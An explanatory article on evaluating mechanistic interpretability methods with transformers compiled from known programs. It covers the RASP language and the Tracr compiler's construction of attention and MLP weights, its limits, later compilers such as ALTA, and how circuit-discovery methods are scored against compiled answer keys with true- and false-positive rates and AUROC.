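# Testing interpretability methods on transformers compiled from known programs

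## Why interpretability methods need models with a known answer

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which algorithm a trained neural network runs. Training gradually adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, until its outputs are right, but nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Researchers therefore pick a behaviour, apply some method to the network, and produce an explanation, such as that certain components find the relevant word and others copy it to the end of the sentence.

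Researchers cannot look up whether an explanation of a trained network is right, because the network's true algorithm is unknown. An engineer testing a spam filter, by contrast, can compare its output with mail that people have already sorted. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that before trusting a procedure for checking explanations, researchers must see it tell true ones from false ones, which requires models whose algorithms are already known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares the field's position to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

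"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" introduces a compiler, Tracr, that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers already know the program, so they can check whether an interpretability method recovers it.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the sequence. At first, this vector encodes the token and its position. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and it works as a shared memory because later layers can read what earlier layers added.

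Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. For a sequence of N tokens, a head computes an N × N table of weights, its attention pattern, in which row *i* gives the share that position *i* takes from every position. Each row sums to 1. If *x* is the table of residual-stream vectors, one row per position, the pattern is

A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ)

and the head adds A x W_OV to the stream. The matrix W_QK settles where each position looks. The matrix W_OV settles what the head copies from there, and into which directions of the stream.

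An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It passes the vector at that position through two weight matrices with a non-linear function in between, then adds the result back at the same position. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers often study, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

A circuit is the subset of these components, and the connections between them, that carries out a given computation. If we picture the whole model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges, the circuit is a smaller graph inside it.

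### Switching components off

Researchers test whether a component belongs to a circuit by replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) and seeing how this affects the model's output. This method, called ablation, has three common kinds.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant, and removing it can break things unrelated to the behaviour being studied. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference inputs, which removes only what varies across the set. Resample ablation replaces the activation with its value on one other input.

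An interchange intervention is the same operation as resample ablation, but usually has a more ambitious purpose. The model runs on a *base* input, except that a chosen component takes the value it would have had on a *source* input. To test a hypothesis about the model's algorithm, researchers can make the same swap in the hypothesized algorithm and check whether its output matches the model's.

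*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites work by Miller and colleagues showing that a circuit's score depends on the ablation used to compute it, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

### Circuits found by hand

Lacking true answers, researchers have mostly used careful human analysis instead. The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, which can be found by collecting the names so far, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

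GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The mean logit difference, the raw score of the right name minus that of the wrong one, was 3.56. Wang and colleagues worked back from the output and traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. In outline, duplicate token heads mark that "John" has appeared before, S-inhibition heads use the mark to steer attention away from "John", and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

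They were also candid about what the circuit leaves out. With everything outside it mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. (Researchers call this property faithfulness: how well the circuit does the task alone.) But when they knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. So they added a stricter requirement, completeness. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the model and C for the circuit. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the gap

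|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small, meaning that the circuit and the model suffer alike when both lose the same heads. Random choices of K gave small gaps. A search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's entire logit difference. (That the two percentages match is a coincidence.) Nor did the analysis cover the MLP layers, although GPT-2 small cannot do the task once all the MLP layers after the first are gone.

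Even so, the circuit became the ground truth for scoring ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits automatically by pruning connections, and papers on many later methods also report results on it.

Gupta and colleagues tested how well this key separates the components that matter from the rest. They ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 sentences of the task, resample-ablated one component at a time, and measured the share of sentences on which the output changed.

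| Components of GPT-2 small | Mean effect | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Outside the circuit | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

On average, a component inside the circuit matters about three times as much as one outside. But the inside mean is higher than the inside upper quartile, so a few strong heads must be pulling it up. About a quarter of the circuit has no more effect than the typical component outside it, and some outside components outranked inside ones. The table also omits the first-layer MLP, whose ablation changed the output 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues had not studied it, so the answer key has no label for it.

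These figures could be evidence against the circuit or against the measurement. A head with a backup may show almost no effect when ablated alone, even if the model uses it on every sentence. The scores may also have a baseline above zero. The formula in *INTERPBENCH* counts an effect whenever the ablated model misses the correct answer, and the original model already prefers the wrong name in 0.7% of sentences, so an ablation that changes nothing would score about 0.007. If the check on GPT-2 small used exactly that formula, the typical component outside the circuit, at 0.008, had almost no effect. Deciding between these readings would require the true circuit, which nobody knows for GPT-2 small.

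People's descriptions of what components do are no more reliable than their lists of components. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, a "previous-token" head, meaning that each position attends to the one before it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, ran the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. When the method under test is itself a language model, it may also remember published answers. Haklay and colleagues built an automated analyst on Claude Opus 4.1, gave it the components of circuits that people had already identified, and asked it to explain what each component does. They found signs that the model was drawing on memory in at least one of the six tasks.

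### Doing without an answer key

Redundancy is one obstacle to judging a circuit without a known answer, because a circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour and still leave out part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and gives the answer if either of them produces it. Each circuit alone scores perfectly on faithfulness but is only half of the mechanism. Something similar happened with their own data, where a smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while their complete circuit was 0.46 away.

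A faithfulness score can also rank a worse circuit above a better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of equal-sized circuits that four automated methods produced on pretrained language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, a standard faithfulness score, computed with resample ablation, was higher for the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well. The paper suggests this happens because replacing everything outside a circuit changes the conditions under which the components inside it operate.

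Interpretability methods could also be judged by whether repeated runs agree, but current methods often fail this test. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), swapping the example inputs for others with the same meaning can yield a substantially different circuit. Even consistent results would not prove much, since a method can be wrong in the same way every time. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed examples of two tasks that a model handles by separate mechanisms, and existing methods returned one merged circuit. The researchers could recognize this error only because they had mixed the tasks themselves.

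Earlier tests of interpretability methods on image classifiers also planted a known answer. Yang and Kim (2019) and Adebayo and colleagues (2020) added correlations between background and label to the images, and Zhou and colleagues (2022) reassigned labels to similar effect, so a good explanation should point to the planted cue. Lindner and colleagues observe that these tests establish the right explanation for only part of the network. When the whole program is known, every intermediate step also has a right answer.

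### A program to look for

Not every program will do, since a transformer cannot run arbitrary code. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a language for the purpose and named it RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Its operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The example that Lindner and colleagues use throughout their paper is a RASP program called frac_prevs, which gives, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It has three lines:

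```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

RASP starts with two variables, `tokens` and `indices`. For the input x, a, c, x, `tokens` holds x, a, c, x and `indices` holds the positions 0, 1, 2, 3. Both are s-ops (sequence operators), variables with one value for each position of the input.

The first line creates a new s-op by checking whether the token at each position is an "x", which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. Each check uses only the token at its own position, so an MLP layer computes this step.

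The second line makes a selector, a table of zeros and ones that says which positions each position reads from. Here the rule is that a position reads from every index less than or equal to its own:

```
        x  a  c  x
x       1  0  0  0
a       1  1  0  0
c       1  1  1  0
x       1  1  1  1
```

A selector is the counterpart of an attention pattern, but it is cruder. It can only include a position or leave it out, while a real attention head can give different positions different weights.

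The third line aggregates by averaging the values of `is_x` at the positions selected in each row of the selector. The first row selects only the first value, so its average is 1. The second row averages 1 and 0 to get 1/2, the third averages 1, 0 and 0 to get 1/3, and the last averages 1, 0, 0 and 1 to get 1/2. The output is therefore 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Selecting and aggregating together correspond to one attention head, and the s-ops they take as input and produce correspond to contents of the residual stream.

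The restrictions in RASP's name are those of the transformer. Information can pass between positions only through a selector and an aggregation, and the selector decides about each pair of positions separately. Loops can't run longer on some inputs than on others, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Within these limits, Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for sorting, counting and checking balanced brackets. One of the bracket checkers uses a version of frac_prevs as a helper. However, no language design will remove the need for a person to write the program, and nobody can write out a strong language model as one.

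A transformer trained on the frac_prevs task may not implement the frac_prevs program, because many procedures can produce the same outputs and gradient descent could find any of them. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer that reached 99.9% accuracy on a harder counting task, with attention patterns resembling those of their RASP program, but they had penalized departures from those patterns during training. They report that without this penalty, trained transformers only occasionally arrived at the RASP solution.

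A known program also specifies which intermediate variables to look for. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) gives the example of a model that must report whether the previous token is A and the current token is B. This computation can be described either as reading out a single variable for "A then B" or as multiplying two variables, one for each token. With a trained network, we don't know in advance which variables it stores. In frac_prevs, the intermediate variable is `is_x`, and the program determines how changing it should affect the output. To test a method's claim that a component holds `is_x`, we can run the model on x, a, c, x but replace that component's value with its value on a, c, a, x, where `is_x` is 0, 0, 0, 1. If the method is right, the output must change from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 0, 0, 1/4.

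## How a program is compiled into transformer weights

Tracr calculates weight matrices directly from the three lines of frac_prevs, without any training. Besides the program, it needs a vocabulary and a maximum input length. An example in DeepMind's documentation for Tracr compiles a program that reverses its input, using a vocabulary of 1, 2 and 3 and a maximum length of five. Given 1, 2, 3, the resulting transformer outputs 3, 2, 1.

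Compilation takes six steps and goes through an intermediate language called Craft, which Lindner and colleagues compare to the assembly language that ordinary compilers produce before machine code. Craft does linear algebra on vector spaces with named dimensions, such as `is_x`, so the compiler can refer to variables by name until it produces the weights.

### Listing what each variable can hold

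Tracr first converts the program into a graph. The built-in variables `tokens` and `indices` are the starting points, each operation is a node, and the output is the end point. In frac_prevs, an arrow runs from `tokens` to `is_x`, and the final average depends on `is_x` and, through the selector, on `indices`.

In the second step, Tracr goes through the graph and lists the values that each s-op can take. The list is always finite because the vocabulary and input length are finite and the program is deterministic. For example, if the vocabulary is "x" and "y" and inputs have at most three tokens, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and the output, the share of "x" among one, two or three tokens, can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr builds these lists with simple rules that never miss a possible value but sometimes include an impossible one, which wastes some space but is otherwise harmless.

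The compiler needs the lists because of how it stores variables. By default, it uses a categorical (one-hot) encoding, which gives a variable with *k* possible values *k* dimensions of the residual stream, with a 1 in the dimension for its current value and 0 in the others. If the possible tokens are a, b and c, then b becomes (0, 1, 0). The alternative is a numerical encoding, which stores the value itself in one dimension.

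Numerical encoding takes less room, but some operations work with only one of the two encodings. An attention head averages what it reads. The average of the numbers 1 and 0 is 1/2, which is the fraction frac_prevs is meant to compute, but the average of the one-hot vectors for a and b is (1/2, 1/2, 0), which doesn't represent any token. So Tracr lets a head copy a categorical variable only if the head never reads from more than one position at once. The variables that determine which positions a head reads from must be categorical (the construction of the head below shows why). The programmer can mark each s-op with its encoding.

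### Turning operations into MLP and attention blocks

In the third step, Tracr builds a piece of transformer to compute each node of the graph separately, using a library of hand-engineered blocks. It merges consecutive elementwise operations so that they need only one block.

Elementwise operations become MLP blocks. When the input and output are categorical, the block is a lookup table with an entry for every value in the list from step two. When an operation combines two categorical variables, the first layer of the block detects which pair of values is present, and the second outputs the result for that pair. The table grows quickly, since a variable with 10 values and another with 20 give 200 pairs. Tracr handles functions of more than two variables by nesting functions of two.

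A numerical input can't index a table directly, so the MLP divides the input range into buckets and assigns each one an output value. Its hidden units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Subtracting one unit from another that is slightly shifted gives a ramp that is flat on both sides, and adding several steep ramps gives a staircase. A staircase is usually a crude approximation to a smooth function, but the possible inputs are known when Tracr compiles the program, so it can place the steps around them.

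Selecting and aggregating become an attention head. A selector compares a value at the position doing the reading, called the query, with a value at each position it might read from, called the key. Because both are one-hot, we can write the selector's rule as a matrix W with a row for each query value, a column for each key value, and a 1 wherever the rule holds. For the selector in frac_prevs, the queries and keys are positions, so W is the same triangle of ones that the selector produces. Multiplying W by a one-hot query on one side and a one-hot key on the other picks out a single entry, which is the score for that pair of positions. This lookup wouldn't work for arbitrary rules if the queries and keys were numerical.

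The softmax then turns each row of scores into weights that sum to 1, by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 1 and 0 would produce only a mild preference, about 2.7 to 1. Tracr therefore multiplies all scores by a large number, 1/T, which is 100 by default. The preference becomes e¹⁰⁰ to 1, or roughly 3 × 10⁴³ to 1, so unselected positions get practically nothing and the selected ones share the attention equally. The full construction is

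W_QK = (1/T)(W + W_BOS)

The extra term W_BOS handles selectors that pick nothing, which RASP allows. On the input x, a, c, x, a selector for the token "b" gives rows of zeros, and aggregating over an empty row gives 0. But softmax weights always sum to 1, and if all the scores are equal, the weight is spread evenly. Without W_BOS, according to DeepMind's documentation, a row that selects nothing would therefore act like a row that selects everything.

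Tracr solves this by starting every input with a beginning-of-sequence token, BOS, which the head can attend to when the selector picks no tokens. The term W_BOS adds a fixed amount β to the score of the BOS position in every row, by pairing a dimension that holds 1 at every position with a dimension that holds 1 only at BOS. With β = 1/2, the scores after scaling are 100 for selected tokens, 50 for BOS and 0 for all other tokens. If the selector picks at least one token, BOS gets a negligible share of the attention. If it picks none, BOS gets nearly all of it, and the head outputs 0 as RASP requires, provided the variable being copied is zero at BOS. Lindner and colleagues adopted the BOS token for practical reasons, but they note that trained transformers sometimes behave similarly.

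The head's other matrix, W_OV, reads the variable being aggregated from that variable's dimensions and writes the average into the output variable's dimensions.

### Fitting the blocks into one model

A transformer alternates attention and MLP layers, and each block must come after the blocks whose results it uses. Finding the smallest model that meets these conditions is a hard combinatorial problem, so in step four Tracr uses heuristics to find a reasonable solution. It computes the longest path from the input to each node, which gives an upper bound on the node's layer, and then applies further heuristics to combine blocks that can run in parallel. The resulting order is always correct, but the model is sometimes deeper than necessary.

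Running blocks side by side can reduce the number of layers a compiled model needs. One of the paper's programs, pair_balance, computes the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing brackets so far, so it uses frac_prevs twice. Its compiled model has no more layers than the model for frac_prevs alone, because the same layers compute both fractions in parallel and the subtraction happens in a final MLP layer that would otherwise be idle. A larger program uses pair_balance to check whether several types of brackets are balanced, meaning that no running balance ever goes below zero and all are zero at the end.

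In step five, Tracr lays out the residual stream by giving each s-op its own block of dimensions, orthogonal to all the others, so that writing one variable can't disturb another. The block stays reserved through every layer, even if the model uses the variable only once. This is wasteful, and Lindner and colleagues experimented with using a learned projection to compress the stream into fewer dimensions. But the layout also makes compiled models easy to check, because we know which variable each dimension holds.

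Step six turns the Craft model into ordinary transformer weights. Tracr merges the blocks that share a layer, splits W_QK and W_OV into the usual query, key, value and output matrices, and pads everything to matching shapes. The program determines the model's width and number of layers. Only this last step depends on the transformer implementation, so supporting a different implementation means rewriting just this step.

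### frac_prevs, layer by layer

The compiled model for frac_prevs has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input: the one-hot token, the one-hot position and the constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and the output, both numerical.

Only two of the four layers do anything. The attention layer that computes the fractions needs `is_x`, which an MLP layer must compute first, but the architecture always begins with attention. So the first attention layer does nothing, the first MLP layer computes `is_x`, the second attention layer computes the fractions, and the last MLP layer does nothing.

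On the input BOS, x, a, c, x, the two working layers give:

| Position | Token | `is_x`, from the first MLP layer | Tokens the second attention layer reads | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | x | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | x, a | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | x, a, c | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | x, a, c, x | 1/2 |

In the row for "c", the scores for BOS, x, a, c and x before the softmax are 50, 100, 100, 100 and 0. The three tokens that score 100 each get a third of the attention. BOS gets around 10⁻²², and the final "x" gets even less. The head therefore writes 1/3 into the output dimension.

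### Counting with an attention head

An attention head can easily compute averages, but many programs need to count. RASP counts with the operation selector_width, which returns the number of ones in each row of a selector. Softmax seems badly suited to counting because its weights add up to 1 whether the row selects two tokens or twenty.

Tracr gets the count from the BOS token. It sets β = 1, so that BOS scores as much as any selected token and the head always reads from it. If a row selects *w* tokens, the attention is split equally between *w* + 1 positions. The head copies a value that is 1 at BOS and 0 everywhere else, so its output is the share that went to BOS:

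x = 1/(1 + w)

The next MLP layer recovers the count, *w* = 1/*x* − 1. Since *x* can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with the denominator limited by the maximum length, the staircase construction needs one step per possible count. The same layer clears the value at the BOS position.

Sorting is a good example, because a number's place in the sorted list is simply the count of numbers smaller than it. For inputs without duplicates, the program comes down to three lines:

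```
below = select(tokens, tokens, <)
place = selector_width(below)
sort = aggregate(select(place, indices, ==), tokens)
```

(The paper prints `<=` in the first line. That would count each token as smaller than itself and shift every position by one, and the accompanying text describes the strict comparison.)

On the input 3, 1, 2, the first attention layer and the first MLP layer compute:

| Token | Smaller tokens, *w* | Attention on BOS, 1/(1 + *w*) | After the MLP layer, 1/*x* − 1 |
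|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The second attention layer moves the tokens. Position 0 reads from the token whose `place` is 0, which is token 1. Position 1 reads from token 2, and position 2 reads from token 3. Each position reads from exactly one token, so the tokens can stay in one-hot form. The variable `place` must also be one-hot, because the second head uses it as its key.

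Programs also use selector_width to compute the length of the input, since a selector that picks every token has a width equal to that length. The program for reversing a sequence uses the length to work out where each token should go.

### What Tracr cannot compile

Tracr accepts a slightly smaller language than RASP. In RASP, a programmer can join any selectors with "and", "or" and "not". Tracr allows this only when the selectors compare the same variables, because it can then merge their rules into one. For example, "the query is at most the key, or the query is 'a'" is a single rule about one query and one key, which fits in a single matrix.

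When the selectors use different variables, "not" and "and" would still be possible. For "not", we flip the signs in W. For "and", we add the two matrices, so that a token scores 2 if both selectors pick it and at most 1 otherwise, and we set the score of BOS to 3/2. After we scale these scores by 100 and apply the softmax, nearly all the attention goes to the tokens that both selectors pick, or to BOS if there are none.

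Adding the matrices can produce the wrong attention pattern for "or". The sum gives a score of 2 to tokens that both selectors pick, 1 to tokens that only one of them picks, and 0 to the rest. All tokens scoring 1 or 2 should get equal attention, but the large multiplier that makes attention sharp enough to imitate a selector turns these scores into 100 and 200. Any token that both selectors pick then gets e¹⁰⁰ times as much attention as a token that only one of them picks.

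Lindner and colleagues prove that, in general, no choice of matrix avoids this when the two selectors, A and B, read from separate subspaces. Suppose B selects a group of tokens. Every token in the group satisfies "A or B" regardless of A, so all of them must score the same. This must hold for every query that A might receive, which is possible only if A's query has no influence on how the head ranks A's keys. Among the tokens that B doesn't select, A alone must decide. Their ranking is also the same for every query, so A has to select the same tokens each time or none at all. The selector in frac_prevs doesn't meet this condition, since position 0 selects one token and position 1 selects two. A single head therefore can't join it by "or" to an unrelated selector, unless one of the two is trivial or some combinations of values never occur.

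Programmers can get around the restriction by combining variables. If selector A compares one pair of variables and selector B compares another, an earlier MLP layer can combine the two queries into one variable and the two keys into another. A single selector can then apply any rule to the combined variables. This makes the model larger, because combining two variables with 10 values each produces one with 100 values. Lindner and colleagues could have made the compiler do this automatically, but they decided against it, partly because of the added size and partly because each selector would no longer match one attention head in the compiled model. This seems like the right choice, since the purpose of compiling the model is to have a clear answer key.

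A program can often avoid the problem. The RASP program that Weiss and colleagues wrote for sorting with duplicates uses an "or" to break ties. The Tracr version instead makes the values distinct by adding a small multiple of each token's position, so 2, 1, 2 might become 2.0, 1.1, 2.2. It then sorts them as it would a sequence without duplicates. With modifications like this, Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper.

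Tracr also leaves out layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales the residual-stream vector at each position. Rescaling would complicate the use of numerical variables, which store their values as magnitudes. The compiled models cannot express a probability distribution over possible next tokens, which is what a language model outputs. By default, each position can also attend to later ones, unlike in a language model. Tracr has a setting that prevents this, but it can change what a program computes. With this setting on, frac_prevs no longer needs its selector to exclude later tokens, and the usual way of finding the input's length stops working.

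### Where the programs come from

A serious test of an interpretability method needs many compiled models, and therefore many RASP programs. These are hard to write because thinking in selectors and averages is unlike ordinary programming. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, tried to generate them with language models. They chose 121 simple algorithms that turn one sequence into another, such as replacing each element with 0 or 1 according to whether its position is even or odd, and asked a version of GPT-4 to implement them. It got 49 right. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the rest by hand and published all 121 programs with their compiled transformers, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters.

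A program had to pass five checks to be accepted. It had to run without errors, match a hand-written Python function on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's own validator, compile without errors, and, once compiled, give the right outputs on the same 1,000 inputs. The last three checks matter because Tracr doesn't turn every valid program into an equivalent transformer. For a test of interpretability methods, a mismatch between program and weights would be worse than a program that computes the wrong function, because the methods' explanations of the model are compared with the program. A program that sorts incorrectly can still be an accurate description of the model, as long as the weights carry it out.

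Thurnherr and Scheurer then used 20 programs as prompt examples and tested language models on the other 101. GPT-4-turbo did best, solving 57 (56%) when given all 20 examples, a description of the language and five attempts at each task. Claude 3 Opus solved 46%. GPT-4-turbo solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so the algorithms were not the obstacle.

Most of the successes were on easy programs. Thurnherr and Scheurer measured difficulty by the number of RASP functions in a program. Most programs in the collection have between 3 and 10, and the hardest has 43. When they weighted each success by difficulty, GPT-4-turbo's score fell to 0.29 out of 1, slightly behind GPT-4o at 0.31. So language models in 2024 could write many small test cases but few of the complex ones, which take people longest to write.

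Those models are now several generations old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with newer ones. Some researchers have instead generated programs in bulk by recombining basic operations at random, but Thurnherr and Scheurer object that such programs are often hard to decipher and don't correspond to realistic algorithms. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) search for a program that fits given examples. They work in C-RASP, a relative of RASP, and can also use automatic checkers to verify properties of the programs.

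### Later compilers

Tracr remains in use, for example in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which compiles its RASP programs with Tracr's procedure. The main later alternative is ALTA, a language and compiler that Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) designed to overcome two of Tracr's limits.

RASP programs can't loop for longer on longer inputs. ALTA compiles to a transformer that uses the same weights in every layer, so each layer is one more pass through the loop, and the model can stop when a variable marks the computation as finished. One of Shaw and colleagues' examples computes parity, which is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Once the parity of a position's left neighbour is known, the position combines it with its own bit. On the input 1, 0, 1, the second position finishes in the first layer and the third position in the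 second layer, giving the parities 1, 1, 0. An input of length N takes N − 1 layers.

The other limit is the size of Tracr's lookup tables. ALTA replaces them with a list of rules, each of which uses only the variables it needs. One of the parity program's rules in effect sets a position's parity to 1 if the position isn't done, its left neighbour is done, the neighbour's parity is 1 and the position's own parity is 0. A single hidden unit of the MLP checks all four conditions. It adds 1 for each true condition and subtracts 3, so the result is 1 if all four hold and 0 or less otherwise, and then it sets any negative result to 0. If the rule applies, the output weights remove the old value and write the new one. The whole parity program needs seven rules.

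Shaw and colleagues wrote a program for SCAN, a benchmark in which the model must translate commands like "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, far too many for a lookup table, but the compiled models need fewer than 2,000 hidden MLP dimensions. They solve every example in the benchmark, though the longest examples take up to 512 layers.

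Shaw and colleagues also trained transformers on the parity task from input-output examples. In principle, a transformer with shared weights and enough layers could have learned the step-by-step program, but none of the trained models behaved as if it had. They handled some longer inputs but failed on inputs with more ones than they had seen in training. A different program, which counts all the ones and looks up whether the total is odd, behaves the same way. It has 31 rules instead of seven but needs only one layer.

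ALTA shares other restrictions with Tracr, including all-or-nothing attention patterns and no layer normalization. Shaw and colleagues suggest ALTA could provide test cases for interpretability tools, but their experiments are about what transformers can express and learn.

Other work puts compiled algorithms inside existing language models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pretrained model to take on the internal representations of a Tracr model, layer by layer. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) writes exact circuits into pretrained weights without training. According to the paper, Tracr is hard to use for this because it assumes bias terms in the MLP layers, a fixed code for each absolute position and no normalization, and modern architectures violate all three assumptions.

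### Language models that write weights directly

In 2026, researchers at MIT reported that a language model could write a small network's weights directly, without a compiler. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had to produce a network for playing the video game Breakout in one reply, without running any code. The model's three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original report. These networks have two hidden layers and are not transformers.

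The resulting networks look much like compiled programs. In the MIT network, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are non-zero, and the units in the second layer work as on/off switches. Goworek and colleagues gave one of Astra's Breakout networks to two language models and asked each to translate it into Python without running it. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra did much worse when there was no obvious program to compile. Its networks for recognizing handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy, while a trained network of the same shape reached 97%.

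*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) includes six tasks in which a model must write a network from scratch. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.863, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.829, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0. With only six tasks and one or two attempts at each, the gap between the top two is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

Goworek and colleagues suggest that networks written by language models could make test cases for interpretability more varied and realistic. Tracr's labels follow from how it builds the weights, but a language model's explanation of a network it designed has to be checked against the network itself. The matching translations do this for Breakout, but only by solving the interpretability problem first. In the more cautious approach of *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model turns a plain-language specification into a Python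 program that constructs the weights. The researchers then certify that the finished network produces exactly the right output for every allowed input, though the certificate doesn't cover the steps the network takes to reach that output.

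## What counts as the right answer, and how a method is scored

Circuit-finding methods return parts of a network, such as attention heads or connections, whereas a RASP program consists of s-ops and selectors. To score a method's answer on a compiled model, researchers must first translate the program into a list of the components and connections the model uses.

### From a program to a list of edges

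The compiled frac_prevs model has six nodes: the embedding (which puts the tokens and positions into the residual stream), attention 1, MLP 1, attention 2, MLP 2 and the output. Because all the nodes share the residual stream, each one connects directly to every later one. Attention 1 can receive input from one node, MLP 1 from two, attention 2 from three, MLP 2 from four and the output node from five, which makes 15 possible edges.

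The program uses four of these connections. MLP 1 uses the token from the embedding to compute `is_x`. Attention 2 uses the positions from the embedding to set its attention weights, and it averages the `is_x` values from MLP 1. The output uses the fraction from attention 2.

| From | To attention 1 | To MLP 1 | To attention 2 | To MLP 2 | To output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | unused | **token** | **position** | unused | unused |
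| Attention 1 | | unused | unused | unused | unused |
| MLP 1 | | | **`is_x`** | unused | unused |
| Attention 2 | | | | unused | **fraction** |
| MLP 2 | | | | | unused |

Based on the table, the nodes attention 1 and MLP 2 are outside the circuit, and the other four are inside. The edge labels depend on what the destination reads, which can be less than what arrives there. For example, `is_x` stays in the residual stream to the end, but the output only reads the dimension that holds the fraction, so the edge from MLP 1 to the output is outside the circuit.

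Edge labels for trained models involve much more guesswork. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) needed a list of true edges for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small when they introduced ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Wherever Wang and colleagues had drawn an arrow between two classes of heads, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the other, which gave 1,041 edges. For another GPT-2 circuit, which completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, they left out many connections implied by the original description, because these would have made up more than half of the answer key. They warn that such keys probably include superfluous edges and miss important ones.

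### From an answer to a score

Suppose a method returns five edges of the frac_prevs model. Three are true (embedding to MLP 1, MLP 1 to attention 2, and attention 2 to output) and two are false. The true-positive rate is the share of true edges that the method found, 3 of the 4, or 0.75. The false-positive rate is the share of false edges that it included, 2 of the 11, or about 0.18. A good method has a high true-positive rate and a low false-positive rate.

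These two numbers depend on how many edges the method keeps, which the researcher can usually adjust. For example, ACDC works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal increases the error by less than a chosen threshold. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Other methods score each edge, and the researcher chooses the cutoff.

To avoid judging a method by one arbitrary setting, researchers compute both rates at many settings and plot them against each other. The result is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Say the method ranks all 15 edges, and the true ones come first, second, fourth and last:

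| Edges kept | True edges among them | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1/11 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 2/11 |
| 14 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 15 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The area under this curve, the AUROC, is 8/11, or about 0.73. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. The top two true edges each rank above all 11 false ones, the third ranks above 10, and the last ranks above none, so the true edge ranks higher in 32 of the 4 × 11 = 44 pairs, or 8/11. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

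Some methods return only a few circuits rather than a full ranking, so the score depends on how the researcher joins the points on the ROC curve. For a method that can return only the five-edge circuit above, the empty graph and the whole model, joining the three points with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.78. Conmy and colleagues use "pessimistic" segments, which treat all the false edges between two points as coming before the true ones, and this lowers the AUROC to 0.61. Under the pessimistic rule, a method that can return only the empty graph or the whole model scores 0, so an AUROC below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that a method ranks edges worse than chance.

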